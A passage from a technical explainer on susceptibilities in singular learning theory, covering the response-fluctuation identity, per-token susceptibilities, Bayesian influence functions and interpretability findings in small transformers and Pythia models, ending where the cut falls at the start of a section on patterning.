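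A model with one weight illustrates the identity. Suppose the excess loss is aw² on the old data and b(w − c)² on the new data, so the new data favor w = c instead of w = 0. Let the observable be w itself, and ignore γ. The mixture's loss is lowest at w = hbc/((1 − h)a + hb). As h increases from 0, this minimum initially moves at a rate of bc/a, so χ = bc/(nβa). The covariance on the old data gives the same value. At h = 0, the posterior is Gaussian and w has variance 1/(2nβa). Only the term −2bcw in ΔL covaries with w, so −Cov(w, ΔL) = 2bc/(2nβa) = bc/(nβa). The new data therefore move w at a rate proportional to its variance around the old solution.

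The identity also reduces the compute needed to study many kinds of data. Baker and colleagues estimate the compute for one checkpoint as mr(T + kF), where m is the number of components, r the number of sampling steps, T the compute for a training step, k the number of probe datasets and F the compute for running the network on one of them. An extra dataset adds runs of the network but no sampling steps. Measuring all 384 heads at a single checkpoint cost them about $2,000 for a Pythia model with 410 million weights and about $5,000 for one with 1.4 billion.

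The name comes from physics, where a magnet's susceptibility is the rate at which its magnetization responds to a weak external field. Physicists can calculate it from the magnet's random fluctuations when there is no field. Here the data shift replaces the field, and the observable replaces the magnetization. Statisticians have long used the same identity between response and fluctuations. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, cite a 1996 paper by Paul Gustafson on how sensitive a Bayesian conclusion is to single observations.

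The identity is exact, but only for the Bayesian posterior and only at the very start of the shift. It does not predict which parameters SGD would reach after a long run on the mixture.

### The response of one component

To study a component, Baker and colleagues needed an observable that reflects that component alone. With u again standing for the weights outside the component C, their observable is

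φ_C(w) = δ(u − u*) · [L(w) − L(w*)]

The delta function δ(u − u*) restricts the average to networks in which every weight outside C has its trained value. The other factor is the excess loss on the training distribution, so φ_C measures how much changes to C alone harm the network's ordinary performance. The usual estimate of the weight-refined LLC is nβ times the average of this excess loss over samples in which only C varies.

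The delta function complicates the sampling, because a sample in which all the weights have moved never has u exactly at u*. The estimate therefore uses two sets of SGLD samples. In one set only the component's weights vary (averages marked C), and in the other all the weights vary (averages marked "all"):

χ̂ = −⟨(L − L(w*)) · ΔL⟩_C + ⟨L − L(w*)⟩_C · ⟨ΔL⟩_all

The second set appears because mixing in new data changes the posterior over the whole network, including how much of the posterior lies near u*. The formula also omits the posterior density at u = u*, a factor that nobody computes. As Elliott and Murfet point out, this factor differs between components but is the same for all data. It therefore rescales all of a component's susceptibilities together without changing their pattern across the data.

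### From whole datasets to single tokens

A dataset such as GitHub contains many different patterns, so its susceptibility alone does not show which of them a head responds to. Baker and colleagues therefore also calculated the response to a single token y in a context x. With ℓ_(x,y) for the loss on that token, the per-token susceptibility is

χ_(x,y) = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_(x,y) − L)

Averaging this over q′ recovers the susceptibility for q′ as a whole. The average of ℓ_(x,y) over q′ is L′ by definition, and a covariance with an average is the average of the covariances, so

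E_q′[χ_(x,y)] = −Cov(φ_C, L′ − L) = χ

Per-token susceptibilities are therefore enough to compute the response to any probe distribution, including one chosen later. Their average over the training distribution q is zero, because mixing q with itself leaves it unchanged.

Baker and colleagues tested this on the shared two-layer transformer by comparing averaged per-token estimates with direct estimates for every head and dataset. The correlation was 0.958, and the best-fitting line had a slope of 9.794. They expected a slope of 10 because their direct estimates used a mixture with 10% new data instead of pure q′. They chose the mixture because w* is more likely to be near a minimum for a distribution close to q. But in the covariance formula, using the mixture only divides the susceptibility by ten, because the loss on the mixture minus the loss on q is exactly a tenth of L′ − L.

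### Expression and suppression

Baker and colleagues standardize per-token susceptibilities before interpreting them. For each component, they subtract the mean over the sampled tokens, and for most analyses they also divide by the standard deviation. They interpret the sign of the result as follows.

- A negative value means that the component supports the token. Changes to the component that make the token less probable tend to be changes that raise the loss overall. Baker and colleagues call this expression.
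- A positive value means that the component opposes the token. Changes to the component that raise the loss overall tend to make this token more probable, so the trained component must be holding its probability down. They call this suppression.

In the article where "Kowalska" follows each "Marta", damaging an induction head raises the loss in general and makes the second "Kowalska" less likely, so the head's susceptibility for that token should be negative. A head that has memorized common phrases might favor "Marta said". Damaging that head would raise the loss in general but make the second "Kowalska" more likely, so its susceptibility for that token should be positive.

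It may seem odd that support has a negative sign. The reason is that φ_C is an excess loss. If we add data that depend heavily on a component, the posterior holds the component's weights more tightly, and the average excess loss falls. In a model with one weight and an excess loss of aw² on the training data, the susceptibility is easy to calculate for different tokens:

| How moving w changes the token's loss | χ · (nβ)² | Effect of the weight on the token |
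|---|---|---|
| Rises by 3aw² | −1 | Supports it more than the average token |
| Rises by aw² | 0 | Supports it as much as the average token |
| No change | +1/2 | None |
| Falls by aw² | +1 | Opposes it |

The third row shows a weakness in the convention. A token unrelated to the weight still gets a positive value, because zero corresponds to the average token, which the weight supports. Standardizing does not fix this, since it also sets zero at an average, taken over the tokens the experimenter sampled. A large positive value is reasonable evidence of suppression, but a small one may only mean that the component supports the token less than average.

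The estimator's second term is another reason for care, because it may produce some of the agreement between heads. For a single token, this term contains the average of ℓ_(x,y) − L over samples in which the whole network varies. If a token's loss rises unusually steeply whichever weights we disturb, the term raises that token's susceptibility for every component, regardless of what the component does. Elliott and Murfet describe a later procedure that standardizes each component and then subtracts each token's mean across components. This removes what all the components share equally and leaves their differences.

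Suppression in this sense also differs from the kind other interpretability researchers study, in which a neuron's output directly lowers the score of certain tokens. Baker and colleagues found no simple connection between the two in a preliminary comparison.

### How χ relates to the refined LLC

The susceptibility χ measures how the average of φ_C responds to a small shift in the data. The shift changes the posterior, while the observable remains the excess loss on q. The average of φ_C gives a refined LLC, and Baker and colleagues motivate the method partly by calling the susceptibility a kind of rate of change of the LLC. However, a refined LLC on the mixture q_h uses a slightly different observable, the excess loss on q_h, so the data shift changes both the posterior and the loss being averaged.

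The product rule gives the size of the difference. Treat the component as the whole model, so that all averages use the same samples, and let λ̂(h) be the refined LLC estimate on q_h. Then at h = 0,

dλ̂/dh = (nβ)²χ + nβ⟨ΔL − ΔL(w*)⟩

The first term is the rescaled susceptibility. The second is the direct effect of measuring the excess loss on different data, which χ does not include.

The second term is not always small. Suppose the excess loss is w² on the training data and 3w² on the probe data. The exact learning coefficient is 1/2 on both and on any mixture of them, so its rate of change is zero. The first term, (nβ)²χ, is −1, and the second is +1, so they cancel. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the settings that Baker and colleagues used, the first term is about −0.03 and the second about +0.17. The estimated refined LLC then rises as we add probe data, even though the susceptibility is negative.

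Both results arise because the loss on the probe data depends more on this weight than the loss on the training data does. A head that is especially useful for code can therefore have both a higher refined LLC on code, as the induction heads do, and a negative susceptibility to code. The two measurements are closely related, but we can't predict the sign of one from the sign of the other.

### Comparing sizes

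The size of a susceptibility depends on how far q′ is from q. If we replace pure code with a dataset that is half code and half ordinary training text, ΔL is half as large at every w, and so is χ, even though the network and the patterns in the code are the same. Baker and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into differences in magnitude between probe distributions. A head with a susceptibility of −0.05 to GitHub and −0.01 to legal text is not necessarily five times as involved in code as in legal text, because GitHub may differ more from the Pile.

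For a single dataset, this scale is the same for every component, so we can still ask which heads respond differently from the others. But each component also has its own unknown factor from the delta function. Elliott and Murfet show that dividing a component's per-token values by their standard deviation removes this factor exactly. The division also removes any real difference in how strongly the components respond overall, leaving the pattern of each component's responses across tokens.

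### The response matrix

The susceptibilities form the response matrix X, which has a row for each probe dataset or single token in its context and a column for each component.

Elliott and Murfet illustrate the idea with a simulated magnet whose structure they knew in advance. The magnet was a 20-by-20 grid of spins, each pointing up or down and tending to align with its neighbors. They used walls to divide the grid into three regions, with A in the left half, B in the upper right and C in the lower right. A wall separated B from C, but both were open to A. They chose two spins in each region and measured how each spin covaried with the total magnetization of every region.

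The resulting six-by-three matrix matched the layout. Each spin covaried most with its own region, at 25 to 41. Spins in B and C had covariances of 11 to 16 with A, but only 0 to 1 with each other's regions. The upper spin in A had a covariance of about 15 with B and 3 with C, and the lower one showed the opposite pattern. A person could have worked out from the matrix alone that there were three regions, that a barrier separated two of them, and roughly where each spin in A was.

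In a neural network, the data correspond to the chosen spins and the components correspond to the regions. The analogy is less secure because nobody can check the result against a known layout of regions. We also need a reason to expect language data to contain distinct patterns that different components could respond to.

### Modes

Chen and Murfet offer a precise definition of such patterns. Make a table with one column for every context x and one row for every continuation y, and fill it with q(y|x)·√q(x), the probability that y follows x multiplied by the square root of the context's own probability. A standard method called singular value decomposition breaks any table into a sum of simple layers. This gives

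q(y|x) · √q(x) = Σ_α s_α u_α(y) v_α(x)

Each layer α is a mode that pairs a weighted group of contexts, v_α, with a weighted group of continuations, u_α, and has a strength s_α.

The simplest case is a pair of tokens that occur only together. Suppose "Buenos" is always followed by "Aires", and "Aires" never follows anything else. This pair is a mode by itself, and its strength is the square root of the probability of "Buenos". If we use two-token contexts, all those that end in "Buenos", such as "in Buenos" and "to Buenos", together form one mode, whose strength is the square root of their total probability. A mode can therefore express a rule that covers many contexts. Most modes in real text are less simple, and their weights can be negative, so we cannot interpret a single mode as a set of probabilities.

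Baker and colleagues used modes to explain why the response matrix should have structure. Suppose a data shift changes which tokens follow each context but not how often each context occurs. They write the shift as a sum of elementary shifts, each of which pairs the contexts of one mode with the continuations of the same or another mode. Because covariance is linear, the susceptibility is then a sum over these pairs, in which each term multiplies the amount of the pair in the shift by the component's susceptibility to it. For many datasets and components at once, this becomes a product of matrices:

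X = CP

Each row of C gives the amount of each pair of modes in one dataset's shift, and each column of P gives how strongly one component responds to each pair. C depends only on the data, while P depends on the network and on the training distribution around which we measure it.

Researchers can't measure C or P directly, because natural language has too many modes to list and no one can collect text in which only one of them has changed. But they can measure X, and the equation is a reason to try factorizing it. Baker and colleagues use principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of columns that account for most of the variation in a matrix. Each principal component has a loading for every head and a score for every token. Heads with similar loadings respond to the data in similar ways, and the tokens with extreme scores show which pattern those heads respond to. Baker and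 colleagues call this approach structural inference.

The equation motivates the method but does not guarantee that it finds the true modes. Real datasets do not meet the condition in the derivation, because GitHub differs from the Pile both in its contexts and in what follows them. The factorization is also not unique, since CR times R⁻¹P gives the same X as C times P for any invertible matrix R. Principal component analysis chooses one factorization on statistical grounds. A layer with eight heads gives a matrix with eight columns, which can contain at most eight independent patterns, so each pattern must blend a great many modes. Experiments must show whether these blends correspond to anything recognizable.

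Researchers can also use the response matrix in reverse, to choose a data shift that should produce a desired change in the components, and this is the basis of patterning.

### Influence functions as a special case

The observable does not have to involve a component. If it is the loss on a test example, and the data shift adds weight to one training example, the susceptibility describes how learning more from the training example would affect the test example. Statisticians have studied this question since the 1970s with influence functions. If ℓ_i is the loss on training example i, ℓ_j the loss on test example j, and H the Hessian of the total training loss at w*, the classical influence of i on j is

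IF(i, j) = −∇ℓ_jᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i

Giving training example i more weight pushes the network's parameters in the direction that lowers ℓ_i. Multiplying this push by the inverse Hessian H⁻¹ gives the change in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the loss is flatter. The dot product of that change with ∇ℓ_j gives the change in the test loss. A negative influence means that giving the training example more weight lowers the test loss.

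In a degenerate network, the Hessian H has no inverse because some directions have no curvature. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant γ to the curvature in every direction before inverting. Practical methods also approximate H because it is so large.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, use the covariance instead:

BIF(i, j) = −Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j)

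The Bayesian influence function (BIF) is the covariance between the losses ℓ_i and ℓ_j on two examples, taken over the localized posterior. It is the susceptibility of ℓ_j to extra weight on example i, apart from a constant factor and the subtraction of L. If the two losses rise and fall together as we disturb the weights, learning more from one example should help with the other.

Kreer and colleagues show that the damped classical influence is the leading term of the BIF when the posterior is close to a bell curve, with the localization strength γ as the damping constant. In a single direction with curvature H and gradients g_i and g_j, both give −g_i g_j/(H + γ). If the direction is completely flat, both give −g_i g_j/γ, which is finite but depends on the experimenter's choice of γ. The BIF captures more than the damped formula when the loss is neither flat nor quadratic. For a loss of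 w⁴, the curvature at w* is zero, so the classical formula treats the direction as flat, but the sampled weights still reflect how quickly the loss rises away from w*.

The BIF and the component susceptibilities are both covariances, but they are sensitive to different properties of the loss. Elliott and Murfet compare them for regular models at large nβ, where the leading term of the BIF depends on the gradients of the two losses. This term vanishes for a component observable because the excess loss has zero gradient at its minimum, w*. The remainder is smaller by a factor of about nβ and depends on the curvature of the token's loss and the third derivatives of the training loss. A component susceptibility should therefore be harder to estimate, but it can reveal features of the loss that don't appear in its gradient or Hessian.

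### A test by retraining

Researchers can check the predictions of influence functions by changing the training data, retraining the model and measuring the test losses. In their main comparison, Kreer and colleagues did this with a ResNet-9 (an image classifier with about two million weights) trained on CIFAR-10 (a standard collection of small labeled photographs).

1. Train one model and use it to estimate the influence of each training image on each of 10,000 test images.
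2. Choose 100 random subsets of the training images and train a new model on each.
3. Predict the test losses of each new model by adding up the influences of the images in its subset.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses.

They compared the BIF with three other methods. EK-FAC, which they consider the state of the art, approximates the Hessian layer by layer with matrices small enough to invert. TRAK compresses the gradients by random projection and makes a rougher correction for curvature. GradSim ignores curvature and multiplies the two gradients together.

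The BIF matched EK-FAC to within the margin of error. It did slightly better when Kreer and colleagues drew the subsets from a smaller pool of images and slightly worse when the pool was larger. Both methods consistently beat TRAK and GradSim, although TRAK might have done better if averaged over several trained models, as its designers intended. EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF on this small network.

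This is good evidence that covariances from one trained network contain information about what different training data would do, but weaker evidence about how much they contain. Kreer and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with five random seeds. The scores varied substantially between seeds, and those for the BIF, EK-FAC and GradSim rose and fell together. Kreer and colleagues suggest that either the score is an unreliable test or influence functions in general do not capture the true effect of individual examples.

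In language models, the BIF has the practical advantage of giving the influence of every token on every other token at once. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, it showed strong correlations between "She" and the French "elle", and between "3" and "three". When Kreer and colleagues measured the influence of 400 training sequences on 18 queries, the BIF was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models. But they did not retrain those models to check that the estimates were accurate.

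Kreer and colleagues did run a retraining test on a much smaller Pythia model with 14 million weights, which they fine-tuned 100 times on random halves of a set of Wikipedia texts. Even after a wide search for good sampling settings, the BIF scored 0.110, against 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for GradSim. The standard deviations were all between 0.10 and 0.13, so the exact ranking is uncertain. They attribute the low score to the difficulty of sampling in language models and expect better samplers to close the gap. This result is more relevant to component susceptibilities than the success on CIFAR-10 is, because component susceptibilities depend on the same kind of sampling and researchers have so far used them mostly on language models.

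## What susceptibilities have found in language models

Since 2025, researchers have computed response matrices for language models with 3 million to 1.4 billion weights. The clearest results come from the smallest, the shared two-layer transformer, because researchers already knew from ablations what most of its heads do.

### Thirteen kinds of text

Baker and colleagues measured per-token susceptibilities for this model at the end of training. They took 20,000 tokens, each with the text before it, from each of 13 parts of the Pile, including computer code, patents, court opinions, emails and mathematics problems. For each layer, they made a matrix with a row for each of the 260,000 tokens and a column for each of the layer's eight heads. They then standardized the columns and applied principal component analysis.

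To interpret a principal component, they took the tokens with the most extreme scores and counted how many matched each of six patterns: word starts, word parts, word endings, spacing, closing brackets and induction patterns. A token matches the induction pattern if it completes a pair of tokens that appeared earlier in the text, and the second token of that pair generally follows the first at most 5% of the time.

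| Component | Share of variance, first layer | Share of variance, second layer | Tokens at opposite ends | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word endings, induction patterns and closing brackets; word starts and spaces | All alike |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Word endings; induction patterns | Separates the induction circuit from the rest |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets at one end; the rest differs by layer | Partly matches the bracket heads |

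Baker and colleagues interpret the first component, which separates word endings from word starts, as word segmentation. A model that reads a stream of tokens has to learn where words begin and end, as infants do with speech.

But a simpler explanation may be that the first component partly measures how easily disturbing the weights worsens a prediction. The preceding text largely determines word endings, repeats and closing brackets, so the trained model can predict them well, and their loss can rise a lot when the weights change. The estimator's whole-network term then raises their susceptibility for every head at once. Ablating head 1:5 also makes closing brackets less likely, which makes it hard to interpret the positive values as suppression by every head.

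### The induction circuit in the second component

The second component has positive loadings on the previous-token heads 0:1 and 0:4, the current-token head 0:5 and the induction heads 1:6 and 1:7. All other heads have negative loadings. Baker and colleagues conclude that the induction circuit expresses induction patterns while the other heads suppress them, and that the roles reverse for word endings.

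These signs only make sense relative to the first component. The second component shows that the induction heads support induction tokens more than the other heads do. On patent texts, induction tokens have more positive susceptibilities than other tokens even for head 1:6, an induction head, although the shift is larger for the multigram heads. Read on its own, the shift for head 1:6 would mean that an induction head suppresses induction.

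Earlier work identified the heads' roles using ablations, so those roles are an independent check on the grouping. The result also holds in the three models trained from other random starting weights, where different heads have these roles. The induction head is 1:0 in one of these models and 1:6 in another, and the third has two, 1:1 and 1:3. Eight heads can be divided into two groups in 127 ways, so chance is unlikely to explain why the right grouping appears in all four models. The current-token head's place in the grouping is less clear. The simplest account of induction involves only previous-token and induction heads, so either the current-token head also contributes to induction or the component also reflects something other than induction.

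The second component accounts for very little of the variance, but that doesn't make induction a minor part of what the model does. A component's share depends on how widely the tokens' susceptibilities vary along it, and the response common to all heads accounts for most of the total variance. In the first layer, the second component accounts for 39% of the variance that the first component leaves unexplained, and in the second layer it accounts for 45%.

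Such structure is easy to miss because its share of the variance is small. Analysts often keep only enough components to explain a fixed percentage of the variance. In the second layer, a threshold of 99% would keep the first component and discard the induction circuit. Small components are also more vulnerable to noise, but Baker and colleagues found little variation in the loadings when they repeated the analysis on ten separate draws of tokens. They did not repeat the SGLD sampling in this test, but the agreement between the four models is some evidence that the sampling was good enough.

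A second analysis used susceptibilities to whole datasets at 29 checkpoints from across training. The second component of the resulting matrix, which explains 10.76% of the variance, again separated the induction heads from the second-layer multigram heads. This is a useful check on the choice of tokens and checkpoint, but both analyses used the same model and the same kind of sampling.

The third component is harder to interpret. Five heads have positive loadings on it. The ablations had linked three of them (0:7, 1:3 and 1:5) to brackets or similar paired constructions. A fourth, 1:4, completes verb-particle phrases and some patterns in web addresses. Baker and colleagues suggest these might count as brackets in a loose sense, but say the match is less clear than for induction.

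### Single tokens

Per-token values can also help explain why a head responds unusually to a whole dataset. Head 0:1 has a much more negative susceptibility to GitHub code than the other heads, but not to court opinions or Hacker News, a technology forum. Baker and colleagues compared it with head 0:0 on 163,000 tokens of code. For both heads, the space token contributed far more to the negative total than any other token. About 43,000 of the tokens were spaces, with an average susceptibility of −1.89 for head 0:1 and −1.49 for head 0:0. This difference accounts for a little under a third of the gap between the heads' negative totals.

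The same token can have susceptibilities of opposite signs in different contexts. For head 0:0, the token "to" usually has a positive value as an English word and a negative one as part of the typesetting command "\to" in scientific papers. For head 1:7, a slash tends to have a positive value in a web address and a negative one between two alternatives, as in "saving/committing".

### The missing correlation with ablation

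Baker and colleagues found negligible correlations between a head's susceptibility for each token and the change in loss after ablating the head by setting its output to zero. They tested heads 0:0 and 1:2 on code and on mathematics problems. We might expect a correlation if susceptibility reflects what a head does.

They take this as evidence that susceptibilities are not redundant. In one legal text, for example, repeated phrases stand out in the susceptibilities of head 1:4 but not in its ablation effects or in the original losses. But ablation is the standard way to find out what a head contributes, so a quantity unrelated to ablation effects might not reflect the head's contribution at all.

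Both conclusions are premature because the first component, which all heads share, accounts for most of the variance. In the second layer, only 0.86% of the variance lies outside it. If the effect of ablation matched this remainder perfectly but was unrelated to the shared part, its correlation with the whole susceptibility would be only √0.0086, or about 0.09. In the first layer, it would be about 0.22. The correlation can therefore be near zero even if ablation effects and susceptibilities differ between heads in nearly the same way. A better test would first subtract each token's average across heads. It would also include the induction heads and head 1:5, whose roles are clearer than those of the two heads in the published comparison.

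Another possible check is to change the data, continue training, and see how the head responds. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), which studies how networks respond to continued training, points out that susceptibilities are averages over a sampled posterior, with no actual training run to compare them with. The agreement with known heads shows that the response matrix contains information about the network's structure, but not that the heads would change as predicted if the data changed.

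### The arrangement of tokens during training

The principal components describe the finished model. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) used susceptibilities to follow the same model through training. For each of 260,000 tokens, they computed 16 susceptibilities, one per head. They then plotted the tokens with UMAP, which represents high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions while trying to keep near neighbors together. UMAP can distort long distances and differences in density, so they also checked the main features in the original 16 dimensions.

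At the end of training, the points form a long, thin body that Wang and colleagues call the rainbow serpent, because they colored the tokens by pattern. Its length corresponds to the first principal component, which explains 95.19% of the variance when both layers are analyzed together. Word endings lie along one side and induction patterns along the other, as in the second component.

This arrangement develops gradually. At 900 steps, the patterns are barely separated. By 9,000 steps, spaces have begun to separate, but word endings and induction patterns are still mixed across the width of the body. By 17,500 steps, those two lie on opposite sides and the body is thicker. Between 9,000 and 17,500 steps, the second component's share of the variance among induction tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. This period nearly matches stage LM4 (8,500 to 17,000 steps), when most of the induction heads'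 development took place according to other measurements. Those measurements were based on where the heads attend and how much the model gains from earlier text, so they are an independent check on the timing.

Wang and colleagues also found an unexpected structure that they call the spacing fin. A group of spacing tokens, such as spaces and line breaks, separates from the main body by step 9,000 and later rejoins it as a projection. The tokens in this group follow other spacing tokens, as in the indentation of computer code. Tokens farther out along the fin tend to follow longer runs of spacing, some of them hundreds of tokens long.

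The fin is not visible in a plot of the first three principal components, so Wang and colleagues infer that it comes from the fourth or later components, each of which accounts for 0.33% of the variance or less. To check that the fin was not an artifact of UMAP, they varied the method's number of neighbors from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and ignored any feature that did not appear every time. They also grouped spacing tokens by the length of the preceding run, averaged the original susceptibilities in each group, and found that the averages changed with length.

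Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to count spaces, possibly using many heads. The evidence for counting is weaker than the evidence for the fin. A long run of spaces may make another space easier to predict, and susceptibilities could change with that predictability even if nothing in the network keeps a count. Wang and colleagues have not explained the mechanism, and the fin has not had an independent test like the ablations used for the induction circuit. Such a test could identify the heads involved and then check whether disabling them makes the model misjudge where an indentation ends.

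All four training runs produced a similar body and a fin, but in only two of them did the spacing tokens separate from the body and then rejoin it. The fin probably also depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, which often gives consecutive spaces a token each.

### Clusters in Pythia-14M

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied susceptibilities to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. They sampled 780,000 tokens, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile, and measured how 32 of the model's components responded to each token. They then looked for groups of tokens that produced similar responses, instead of interpreting principal components.

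They first standardized each component's values and subtracted each token's average across components, so that the shared response would not dominate the distances between tokens. They then connected each token to its 45 nearest neighbors, giving closer neighbors stronger links. A good cluster in this network has strong links inside it and weak links to everything else. Conductance measures this. For a set S that contains no more than half of the network's total link strength,

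conductance(S) = (strength of the links that leave S) / (sum of the link strengths of all tokens in S)

If the links of the tokens in a set have a total strength of 100, and the links that lead outside the set have a total strength of 20, the set's conductance is 0.2. A random set of tokens has a conductance close to 1, because nearly all its links lead outside.

It would take far too long to check every possible set, so Gordon and colleagues searched around one token at a time.

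1. Pick a random token that the search has not yet dealt with.
2. Simulate a random walk along the links that occasionally jumps back to the starting token, and rank the tokens by how often the walk visits them.
3. Starting from the top of this ranking, find the cutoff that gives the set with the lowest conductance.
4. If the set contains more than 99% of the tokens reached, treat them as part of the undifferentiated main body and remove them from the list of starting points. If it has fewer than 20 tokens, discard the starting token as isolated. Otherwise, save the set as a cluster.
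5. Repeat until less than 0.1% of the tokens remain.

This produced 510 clusters with an average of 976 tokens each. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a label for each cluster, and Gordon and colleagues reviewed the labels. They also examined 30 random clusters more closely and found that, in most of them, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens.

Many clusters separate different uses of the same token. Asterisks that mean multiplication are in one group of clusters, and asterisks that mark italics are in a different cluster. An opening parenthesis belongs to different clusters in "f(x)" and in a list of options such as "(a)". Quotation marks that open a quotation are in different clusters from those that close one.

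Other clusters group different tokens. One contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, and another contains various letters used as variables after a multiplication sign. Some related clusters form sequences. In web page markup, for example, separate clusters cover the opening angle bracket, the tag name, the attributes and the parts of the closing tag.

Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters through modes. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, they have similar weights on the modes, so the components should respond to them similarly. The examples fit this account but do not test it directly, because no one can compute the modes of real text.

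Gordon and colleagues tested the method more directly by comparing it with random noise. They repeated the measurements with nβ set to 0 instead of 3, so the samples were random perturbations around w* that did not depend on the loss.

| | Localized posterior | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters found | 510 | 288 |
| Average size, in tokens | 976 | 567 |
| Average variety of tokens (entropy) | 1.23 | 0.94 |
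| Variance explained by the first component | 71% | 87% |

With random noise in place of posterior samples, the components' responses were more alike, and the clusters no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. Sampling from the posterior therefore adds information. But random noise still produced more than half as many clusters as posterior sampling did, so a cluster alone is not evidence that the sampler has captured the shape of the loss surface.

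Gordon and colleagues repeated the clustering on five larger Pythia models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion weights. They found between 241 and 358 clusters in each, compared with 510 in Pythia-14M, and most matched patterns they had already found in that smaller model. They suggest they found fewer because sampling is harder in larger models, distances become noisier with more components, and models that respond to more patterns may have less distinct clusters. The 510 clusters from Pythia-14M were still more tightly connected than random sets when measured in the larger models. The patterns therefore persist at larger scales, but the method has not yet shown much about what larger models learn that smaller ones don't.

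### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Gordon and colleagues also compared their clusters with the features of sparse autoencoders, one of the most widely used tools for interpreting language models. As a model processes a token, it represents the token and its context as a list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite this list as a combination of a few features chosen from a large dictionary. If a is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes

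z = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc), â = W_dec z + b_dec

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and â is the reconstruction of a. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b so that â is close to a while most entries of z are zero. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature to work out what it represents. Autoencoders use activations, while susceptibilities use disturbances of the weights, so agreement between them would be informative.

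No ready-made autoencoders existed for Pythia-14M, so Gordon and colleagues used those for Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million weights. These autoencoders rewrite a layer's 512 activations as a combination of 32,768 features, with a separate dictionary of features for each of the three layers used.

1. Take up to 30 tokens from a cluster, each with a window of about 60 tokens of surrounding text.
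2. Run Pythia-70M on each window and record the strength of every feature at every position.
3. Count a feature as active on the chosen token if its strength there is at least 0.1 and is at or above the 90th percentile for that window.
4. Declare a match if a strongly activated feature is active on at least 80% of the chosen tokens.

By this rule, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a matching feature. Gordon and colleagues also measured how often each matching feature was active on tokens from 20 other randomly chosen clusters. Almost all the features were active on less than 5% of those tokens, so the matches do not come from features that are active everywhere.

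Token identity could explain many of these matches. A feature that detects the word "will" would match a cluster consisting of "will", even if the two methods had nothing else in common. The average entropy of 1.23 is equivalent to a cluster of between two and four equally common tokens, depending on the base of the logarithm. A better baseline would be the match rate for groups of tokens formed by spelling alone.

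The clusters without a match are also hard to interpret. Several features can be active on one token, while the clustering puts each token in only one cluster, and the two methods may divide the same patterns differently. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate. The comparison shows that the two methods find some of the same regularities in text, but not that they describe the same mechanism, because the features and clusters come from different models.

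### A known circuit in Pythia-1B

A stricter test is to find which parts of a large model carry out a task, then check whether measuring the geometry of the loss identifies the same parts. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) did this with Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights, in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They measured quantities related to the LLC instead of susceptibilities, but their results are still relevant because both methods assume that the shape of the loss around a component's weights reflects what the component does.

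The task was to complete strings of nested brackets. Ji and colleagues divided the model into 144 components: 128 attention heads and 16 blocks of ordinary neurons (MLPs). They used ablation, path patching and other interventions to identify a circuit of 26 components that encode the brackets, keep track of which ones are open, and choose the right one to close. When they removed the part of the activations that stores the open brackets, accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Accuracy stayed at around 60% when they removed random parts of the same size.

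They then measured the loss geometry of every component at 154 checkpoints. For the main measurements, they added small random changes to one component at a time and kept only those that left the model's predictions almost unchanged. They avoided SGLD here because at standard settings it moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the predictions. Their loss was the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which makes the checkpoint an exact minimum.

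Near such a minimum, the loss is approximately quadratic, and each direction adds between 0 and 1/2 to the LLC estimate, depending on its curvature. The Fisher information matrix contains these curvatures, and Ji and colleagues estimated their distribution by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by random vectors. From this distribution, they could calculate the quadratic part of the estimate for any nβ and γ without drawing new samples. In the region where predictions stay intact, the quadratic part was nearly the whole estimate, and at one typical setting the next correction changed it by about 0.03%.

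On artificial strings at the final checkpoint, LLC estimates ranked the 144 components in roughly the same order as ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16. Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit on natural text, so different components may matter there.

The results over training are also mixed. Between neighboring checkpoints, changes in a component's total curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its ablation effect. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's ablation effect with the median across all components, the median correlation was still 0.50. Most of the agreement therefore comes from a trend across the whole model, although 82% of components also showed some agreement specific to them.

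At a very large nβ, the LLC estimate approximately counts the constrained directions, and changes in this count were more specific to each component. But these changes had a correlation of only 0.09 with changes in ablation effects for components inside the circuit, compared with 0.47 for those outside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important mainly by having a stronger effect along directions that are already constrained, which increases the total curvature but not the count.

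Components with overlapping functions are a further difficulty. The eight heads of the first layer partly substitute for one another, so removing all of them does much more damage than would be expected from removing each one separately. Changes in the sum of their curvatures correlated at 0.71 with changes in the sum of their separate ablation effects, but at only 0.03 with changes in the effect of removing all eight together.

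## Choosing training data to change what a network learns

The most direct way to test a measured link between data and structure is to change the data, retrain, and see whether the structure changes as predicted. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) turn this test into a method for choosing data. They start with the change they want in the network and use the response matrix to work out which change in the training data should produce it.

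### Inverting the response matrix

Let Δh list the changes in the weight that each token or training example receives, and let Δμ list the resulting changes in the observables' posterior averages. For small changes,

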